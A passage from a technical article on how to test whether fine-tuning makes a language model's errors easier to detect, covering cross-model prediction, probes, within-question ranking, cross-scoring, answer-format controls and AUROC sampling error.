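| Predictor | AUROC for A's answers | AUROC for B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B had a 2.6-point advantage in predicting itself, and model A had none. If B is a better predictor overall, that would help it on both sets of answers, so the average of the two self-advantages, 1.3 points, is a fairer measure.

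### When the other model knows the answers

A stronger model may predict another model's errors well because it can answer the questions correctly itself. It can then check the other model's answers without any information about that model's uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama itself did. This does not show that Llama lacks useful internal uncertainty, since Mistral's knowledge may have helped more with the ranking than Llama's uncertainty did.

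In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection by running the test with and without the target model's answer. They fine-tuned predictors on about 10,000 graded responses to MMLU questions and tested them on about 3,500 others. Without the answer, the predictor can't check it and must estimate whether the target model will answer correctly. The table shows AUROC.

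| Model that answers | What the predictor sees | Llama 3 70B as predictor | Qwen2.5 72B as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Question and answer | 0.784 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Question | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Question | 0.732 | 0.763 |

When the answer was shown, Qwen predicted Llama's errors almost nine points better than Llama did. When it wasn't, the lead shrank to less than a point. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead when the answer was shown to its greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. A comparison of Gemma 3 models shows the effect of knowledge more starkly. The 4B model correctly judged whether its own answers were right 68.7% of the time, while the 27B model correctly judged the same answers 83.1% of the time.

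Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged access to their own correctness, but their question-only results don't fully exclude a small advantage. The self-advantage in AUROC, averaged over both directions, was 1.3 points for the pair in the table, 0.9 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. Each AUROC has a standard error of about one point, so noise could explain advantages of this size.

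With the answer shown, the average self-advantage was negative, at −1.7 points for the larger pair and −1.4 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One possible reason is that a model that gives a wrong answer because it has learned a false fact will also tend to accept that answer as a judge, while another model may not have learned the same false fact. This explanation fits a test without any training, in which Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five models' answers but had a lower AUROC on its own answers (0.794) than on those of the other four (0.819 to 0.844).

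Xiao and colleagues also trained a single Qwen3 8B predictor on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen3 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a predictor trained only on Qwen3 8B's answers. The combined predictor had eight times as many examples, which probably explains some of its lead. But it needed little information about which model had answered. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

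After training on MMLU, the combined predictor reached an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, about the same as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (0.895). A predictor can therefore transfer this well using general knowledge and estimates of which questions are hard, without access to the answering model's uncertainty.

### Questions on which two models disagree

Even when the answer is hidden, B's own uncertainty about a question is a good predictor of whether A will get it wrong, because models tend to have learned the same facts. A and B could therefore predict A's errors equally well even if both relied entirely on internal uncertainty.

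Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to remove this overlap. They gave several models mathematics problems and factual questions without supporting passages, and trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's hidden states for the question, and an external probe used another model's. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The researchers trained the probes on all questions, then tested them separately on those that only one of the two models got right.

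The table shows by how many points the self-probe's AUROC exceeded the best external probe's. The values are averages over layers, and each range covers four target models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Question set | All questions | Questions with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | −1.4 to 1.7 | 0.0 to 3.2 |
| TriviaQA | −1.0 to 1.8 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | −1.2 to 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

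On the full sets, only one of the four models had a clear self-advantage, but nearly all of them did when the models disagreed. On the MATH problems, the self-probes scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than the external ones even under disagreement. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge about their recall of facts but not about their mathematical reasoning.

The advantage is small in absolute terms. The gain of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues describe is a share of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score. Their figures imply that the self-probes' AUROC on the disputed factual questions was only about 0.5 to 0.6, even at the best layer. Probes' accuracy on the full sets therefore comes mostly from information that the models share.

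The test may also be unfair to the external probe. On these questions, the external model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so if the probe has learned to use the external model's uncertainty as a stand-in for the target's, it will be misled. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the external probe does worse, not because the self-probe does better. Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disputed questions are harder and this might favour self-probes. They reply that harder questions should hurt both probes equally, but the external probes lose more. Reliance on the external model's uncertainty would also cause this larger loss.

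Even so, a stand-in can mislead only if the external model's hidden states contain information specific to that model, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. Kadavath and colleagues found similar evidence without an external probe. Model A's average confidence was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right. Model B's average confidence was 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on questions that only A got right.

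On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network. This is consistent with a signal that appears as the model retrieves a fact. Ashuach and colleagues also gave the target model only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on the resulting hidden states kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of the signal therefore seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question, and models trained on similar text share much of that familiarity.

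The same design could test whether fine-tuning adds information about uncertainty to the model's hidden states. Researchers would train one probe on the original model's hidden states and another on the tuned model's, both to predict the tuned model's errors. If the first probe did as well as the second, the tuned model's hidden states would offer no measurable extra information about those errors.

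### Changing what the model knows

Another way to separate the model's knowledge from question difficulty is to change what the model knows and ask the same question again. A detector that only recognises hard questions should give the same score before and after the change.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this by adding source material. They had trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. Adding the accompanying articles to TriviaQA questions also raised the average estimate, with larger increases for shorter articles, where the answer is presumably easier to find.

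The trivia comparison has no control with an irrelevant article, so some of the rise in confidence could come from adding any background text. Suppose confidence goes from 0.30 to 0.70 with the right article and to 0.55 with an unrelated article of the same length. Only 0.15 of the 0.40 increase would then depend on the article's content.

Kadavath and colleagues came closer to such a control by adding hints to GSM8K mathematics problems, on which they had not trained the predictor. The predictor's confidence generally rose as they showed it more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions written by the model raised confidence less than correct ones, though they still partly misled it. Solutions to other problems lowered confidence. These came from the same dataset, so they should have had a similar length and style on average. Extra text alone therefore does not explain the rise, at least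 for mathematics.

These results rule out a predictor that gives each question a fixed difficulty score. They don't establish that the predictor uses the model's internal uncertainty, because the new information, such as the article's mention of Idaho, is in the prompt, where another capable model could also find it.

Teaching the model the fact through fine-tuning would be a stricter test, since the prompt would stay the same. For example, researchers could choose 1,000 obscure facts that a model does not know, teach it a random half of them, and check whether a detector gives lower risk scores to the questions the model has learned to answer. A baseline that sees only the question could not distinguish the two halves, so its AUROC should be about 0.5.

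This test also needs a control for familiarity. If the training texts mention only the people in the taught half, a detector could succeed by reacting to names the model has recently seen. Researchers should therefore also train the model on texts of equal length about the people in the other half that do not answer the test questions. Fine-tuning can also shift the hidden states, so a probe trained beforehand might fail even if the information is present. To check for this, researchers should also train a new probe on a separate set of taught and untaught facts.

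The closest experiment again tests predictions about behaviour. Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to predict its own responses and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its responses to other prompts, but the training included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The predictions therefore partly followed the change in the weights, as confidence should after a model learns a new fact.

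### Ranking answers to the same question

The third design samples right and wrong answers to the same question and measures how often the detector gives the wrong answer the higher score. Question difficulty is the same for both answers, so the detector cannot use it to tell them apart.

As with pooled tasks, AUROC can be high even when the detector ranks the answers to each question no better than chance. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions ten times each, getting nine of ten answers right on every easy question and one of ten on every hard question. A detector scores every answer to an easy question 0.1 and every answer to a hard question 0.9.

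| Wrong answer to | Right answer to | Share of all pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Easy question | 81% | 1 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9% | 0.5 (ties) |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9% | 0.5 (ties) |
| Easy question | Hard question | 1% | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90, and the detector is perfectly calibrated. Only 1,800 of the one million pairs compare two answers to the same question, so the detector's failure within questions barely affects the AUROC.

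In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used within-question ranking to define how much a model knows about a fact. Their measure, K, is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. They tested three open models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the reference answer if it was missing.

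One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how four methods scored Gemma 2 9B's answers. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. "Self-judged" is the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked.

| Answer | Correct | Sequence probability | Adjusted for length | Self-judged | Probe |
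|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, although the model would almost always have answered "BMW". But the probe scored every answer below 0.5, so an application with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the correct answers too. Ranking answers to the same question does not test whether scores are comparable between questions.

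Across all three models and four kinds of fact, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on the model's output probabilities. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best such score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B. For about 9% of questions, the model did not produce the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer.

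These results are good evidence that hidden states can contain more information about correctness than the outputs show, which a readout gain requires. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question, so it could not lower its loss by learning which questions were hard. However, the right answers were the model's most probable ones, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer typical answers to unusual ones. That preference cannot explain the Volvo example, where the probe gave the most probable answer one of the lowest scores, but it may have affected other questions.

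Detectors can generally score above chance on within-question tests by using the form of the answers, such as their length. Suppose that in 100 pairs the wrong answer is longer in 60, shorter in 20 and equally long in 20. A detector that gives longer answers higher risk scores ranks 60 pairs correctly and ties on 20, so it scores 70% when ties count as half. On the 20 pairs with equal lengths, it scores 50%. Researchers should therefore compare answers of similar length, or at least report the result for such pairs separately.

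*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controlled for length by using only the first 48 tokens of each answer, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. It tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers several times for each token, using logic puzzles instead of factual questions. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

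In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, all from the second set, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 84%. It is probably above chance, which would mean that question difficulty isn't the whole explanation. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was also in the text. On GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time, the same comparison was inconclusive.

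The test does not suit every detector. Semantic entropy measures how unsure the model is about a question as a whole, so all answers to that question get the same score and the result is always 50%. That result does not show that semantic entropy ignores the model's uncertainty. To rank individual answers, researchers can use the total probability of the group that contains each answer, as Kapoor and colleagues do in their sampling baseline. The test also excludes questions on which the model always gives the same wrong answer, unless researchers add a correct answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

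## How to combine the tests in one evaluation

Each test so far leaves at least one explanation open, but together they can rule out more. Suppose an evaluator has a base model, its fine-tuned version and 2,000 test questions from the dataset used for tuning, and finds that a detector's AUROC is higher after tuning. The table lists the steps in order and the result expected under each explanation.

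| Step | Better internal uncertainty | Readout gain | Dataset pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and grade both sets of answers | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Cross-score them | Tuned uncertainty does better on both sets | Tuned uncertainty does better on both sets | Tuned uncertainty does better on both sets |
| Match answer format | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains |
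| Compare with question-only and answer-only baselines | Gain remains among answers that the baselines rate as equally risky | Gain remains among such answers until formats match | Gain mostly disappears among such answers |
| Test on unseen datasets | Gain persists, at least on similar tasks | Gain persists if the tuned model keeps its answer format | Gain shrinks or reverses |
| Change what the model knows | Tuned model's scores follow the change more closely | Same, but only until formats match | No improvement |

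Changed answers can raise AUROC even if none of the three explanations in the table is true. Cross-scoring separates this effect from the three explanations, but it does not show which of them is true.

### Freeze and grade both sets of answers

The evaluator saves one answer per question from each model and uses these 4,000 answers throughout. For detectors that compare samples, each model also writes ten further answers per question. One grader judges both models' answers by meaning, without knowing which model wrote which answer. If either model declines a question, the evaluator should drop it for both so that the two AUROCs cover the same questions. The number of refusals should be reported separately.

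Strong language models usually agree when grading short factual answers. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview grade up to 200 TriviaQA answers, and the models gave the same verdict on 97.7% of the answers that all three graded. However, Gemini's safety filters blocked it from grading nearly 30% of the answers, and skipping sensitive questions changes which questions the test covers.

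A single saved answer can also be wrong even if the model usually gets the question right. Dubanowska and colleagues raise this problem with RAGTruth, which has one fixed response per prompt from each model. Repeating the analysis with a second saved answer per question shows how much the results depend on which answer was saved.

### Cross-score them

The evaluator now computes four AUROCs, one for each combination of answers and uncertainty from the base and tuned models. The way to pair one model's answers with the other's uncertainty depends on the detector. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so the evaluator can pair the tuned model's entropy with the grade of the base model's answer. For sequence probability, the evaluator runs the base model's answer through the tuned model to get a probability for each token. SelfCheckGPT compares the base model's answer with the tuned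 model's samples. A probe needs separate training for each combination.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Base uncertainty | Tuned uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base answers | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Tuned answers | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.04 | |

An ordinary before-and-after comparison would report only the rise from 0.72 to 0.82. To split this gain of 0.10, the evaluator can switch the uncertainty first and then the answers, which gives 0.06 + 0.04. Switching the answers first gives 0.02 for the answers and 0.08 for the uncertainty. Neither order is more correct, so the evaluator averages them:

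- changed uncertainty: (0.06 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.07
- changed answers: (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03

The two parts always add up to the total gain. This average is the Shapley value for two factors. Seo and colleagues also cite Shapley analysis when they subtract a question-only baseline, but they use only one order, so the result can depend on which factor comes first. Li and colleagues scored the base answers with tuned entropy but not the tuned answers with base entropy, so they have data for only three of the four cells.

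In the invented example, changed answers account for less than a third of the gain. The remaining 0.07 is not yet evidence of better internal uncertainty, because "tuned uncertainty" here means whatever the detector computes from the tuned model. Semantic entropy would also improve on both sets of answers if the tuned model worded its samples more uniformly, or if it tended to spread probability over more answers on risky types of question.

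Differences in style can also distort the result. If the base model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the tuned model would write "Canberra", the tuned model may assign the longer answer a low probability even though it gives "Canberra" alone a high one. The evaluator should repeat the cross-scoring with both models' answers in the same format.

### Match answer format

Prompting the base model for short answers is the simplest control, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments it made answer lengths more uniform only on SQuAD. A more dependable method is to have a separate model reduce every saved answer and every sample to the bare answer. This extraction model should be given the question but not the reference answer, which it might copy. The evaluator then checks that the extracted answers from the base and fine-tuned models have similar lengths, and that samples with the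 same meaning have similar wording. For detectors based on token probabilities, the base and fine-tuned models also need the same examples of short answers in the prompt, so that short answers are likely under both.

If the part due to changed uncertainty falls from 0.07 to 0.02 after extraction, about 0.05 came from phrasing. If it stays near 0.07, phrasing does not explain it.

Sampling settings can also hide or exaggerate a readout gain. Li and colleagues compared the original Qwen model on TriviaQA with the best of their models trained for variety. The tuned model led by 10.7 points at a sampling temperature of 0.8, by 0.2 points at 1.0, and by 8.1 points at 1.2 with a few more samples. Some of this variation is probably noise, but the variation makes a comparison at a single temperature hard to trust. The evaluator can choose the best temperature for each model on separate validation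 questions, then compare the models at those temperatures.

### Compare with the baselines

The evaluator trains a question-only baseline on each model's errors, using graded answers to questions outside the test set. The evaluator also trains an answer-only baseline, which uses only the answer's text or length. A detector's gain is more convincing if it is larger than the gains of these baselines.

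A more direct check is to sort the test answers into, say, five groups by a baseline's risk score and compute the detector's AUROC within each group. If the AUROC gain is 0.10 overall but 0.02 within the groups, most of it comes from giving higher scores to answers that already looked risky from the text. For detectors that score individual answers, a stricter check is to rank right and wrong answers to the same question.

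### Test on unseen datasets

The evaluator repeats the comparison on a dataset that was not used to tune the model or the detector. Suppose that matching the format left the 0.07 almost unchanged, but the total gain on the unseen dataset is 0.01 instead of 0.10. Tuning then helps mainly on questions like those in the training set. It is unlikely to have improved internal uncertainty in general, and more likely to have fit a dataset pattern or made a real improvement limited to that kind of question. A developer whose users ask other kinds of questions should not expect errors to be much easier to detect.

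The small gain could also be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. If changed uncertainty adds 0.04 on the unseen dataset and changed answers remove 0.03, the total is still 0.01, but part of the improvement has carried over. Cross-scoring on the unseen dataset would show whether this happened.

### Change what the model knows

The evaluator can distinguish a dataset pattern from a narrow but real improvement by running the fact-teaching test from the previous section on copies of both models, using the same kind of facts as the training set. Both copies are taught the same random half of the facts, and the detector should then give higher risk scores to the untaught half.

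If the detector separates the taught half from the other better with the tuned model, after matching formats, tuning probably improved the model's uncertainty estimates for this kind of fact. If it separates them equally well with both models, a dataset pattern is the more likely explanation. The comparison is fair only if both models learned about the same number of facts, so the evaluator should check their accuracy on the taught half.

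An easier but weaker version adds a passage containing the answer to the prompt for a random half of the questions and an unrelated passage for the rest.

### Sampling error

Differences of a few points can easily arise by chance, particularly when wrong answers are rare. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC A computed from n_w wrong and n_r right answers:

SE² ≈ (2A²/(1 + A) − A²) / n_w + (A/(2 − A) − A²) / n_r

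With A = 0.75 and 150 wrong answers among 2,000, the variance is 0.0804/150 + 0.0375/1,850 = 0.00056, so the standard error is about 0.024 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. Nearly all of the variance comes from the first term, so adding more right answers would barely narrow the interval.

For two independent AUROCs of this precision, the difference has a standard error of 0.033, and a gain would have to exceed about 0.065 to be significant at the 5% level. A paired test uses the fact that both scores cover the same answers. An unusually hard set of answers then lowers both AUROCs, and much of the error cancels:

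SE²(difference) = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

Here r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.015, and a gain of 0.03 is just about detectable.

Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases a medical study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement over an AUROC of 0.80. In the setting here, their figures for continuous scores correspond to the number of wrong answers, with an equal number of right ones:

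| Improvement | Weakly correlated scores (0.3) | Strongly correlated scores (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,807 | 909 |
| 0.04 | 693 | 225 |
| 0.06 | 304 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 107 | 36 |

The standard paired test for comparing two AUROCs is DeLong's, which divides their difference by an estimate of that difference's standard error. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that this standard error accounts for how the two AUROC estimates vary together. The test suits comparisons within one row of the cross-scoring table, such as 0.72 against 0.78, where the answers and grades are the same.

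The total gain from 0.72 to 0.82 needs a different method, such as a bootstrap, because the two models' answers have different grades. The evaluator draws 2,000 questions at random with replacement, keeps both models' answers, grades and scores for each, and recomputes all four AUROCs. Repeating this a few thousand times gives standard errors for the total gain and for both of its parts.

Ready-made software may need adjusting for this purpose. *pROC*, a statistics package, draws 2,000 resamples by default and resamples the two classes separately. This can't be done for both models at once if one answers a question correctly and the other answers it incorrectly. If the test includes several phrasings of a question, they should stay together in each resample, because they are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole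 questions for this reason. It also runs a null test on two samples from the same model. An evaluator can do the same by treating a second run of the base model as the tuned model. The gain should then be close to zero.

In the invented example, suppose the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.02 for the gain on each dataset. The true gain on the unseen dataset, estimated at 0.01, could then plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.05, so the evaluator cannot say whether any of the improvement carried over. However, the drop in gain from 0.10 to 0.01 is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance.

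Running a model with several random seeds does not measure this error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For example, one model may get 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another 52. Even if both always repeat their answers, so that new seeds change nothing, data noise gives each count a standard deviation of about five questions.

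In Hu and colleagues' results for the original Llama on SQuAD, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.715 with a standard deviation of 0.0014 over three seeds. Fewer than 200 of the 2,000 answers were wrong, so the Hanley-McNeil standard error is at least 0.021, or at least 15 times the standard deviation across seeds. The average gain of 5.9 points from low-rank tuning is therefore only about two standard errors of an unpaired difference. A paired analysis would probably be more precise, and similar gains for the other two models make chance a less likely explanation.

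Repeated runs still help reduce prediction noise. Wang finds that this noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging each question's results over several runs can make a test much more sensitive. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference in accuracy from 11 points to between two and four. The improvement may be different for AUROC because it is not an average over questions.

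None of these tests covers variation between training runs. DeLong's test treats both models as fixed, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out, and so does the bootstrap over questions. A significant gain shows that one tuned model's errors are easier to detect. To claim this about a fine-tuning method, the evaluator needs several training runs.

### Published guidelines

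Dubanowska and colleagues propose guidelines for evaluating detectors that use a model's internal states. Researchers should start from a rigorous, mathematical definition of hallucination and then:

1. compare the detector with naive classifiers based on features of the training set, such as the task type;
2. compare it with simple linear probes;
3. train or tune it on one dataset and evaluate it on another, even if the method is nominally unsupervised;
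4. check that it obeys logical rules such as negation;
5. try to locate the incorrect part of the answer.

The first guideline covers the question-only and answer-only baselines if researchers choose suitable features, and the third covers unseen datasets. The guidelines omit cross-scoring, format matching, changing what the model knows, and any discussion of sampling error. Cross-scoring does not apply to the case they address, which has only one answering model, but the other omissions matter for any detector.

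The procedure here does not cover the fourth and fifth guidelines. Under the fourth, a detector that gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a low risk score should give its negation a high one. This check is useful for probes on statements, but semantic entropy does not score statements this way. The fifth, locating the error, matters more in long answers than in short factual ones.

### Cost and access

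The table assumes 2,000 test questions and ten samples per question from each model. "Text" means the evaluator needs only the models' written answers.

| Step | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and grade | 4,000 answers to write and grade, 40,000 samples | Text |
| Cross-score semantic entropy | Almost nothing beyond the samples | Text |
| Cross-score sequence probability | Each model reads the other's 2,000 answers | Token probabilities for supplied text |
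| Cross-score probes | Four probes and separate graded training answers | Hidden states |
| Match format by extraction | 44,000 short extractions, then new detector scores | Text, plus token probabilities for detectors that use them |
| Question-only and answer-only baselines | Graded training answers from both models | Text |
| Unseen dataset | About the same again for each dataset | As above |
| Change knowledge in the prompt | New answers and samples with relevant or unrelated passages | Text |
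| Change knowledge by training | Teaching texts and a further training run for each model | Weights or a fine-tuning service |

Grading can be expensive. Hu and colleagues paid roughly $150 to have Claude and Gemini grade 200 answers. At that rate, grading 4,000 answers would cost about $3,000. A cheaper grader can handle the full set if people or stronger models check a sample.

An evaluator who sees only the model's text output can still run most of the procedure with semantic entropy. If resources are limited, cross-scoring should come first because it reuses the existing samples, followed by extraction and a test on one unseen dataset. Teaching the model new facts is the most demanding step, and it is worth doing mainly when a gain remains after format matching and baseline comparisons but it is still unclear whether the model's uncertainty has improved.
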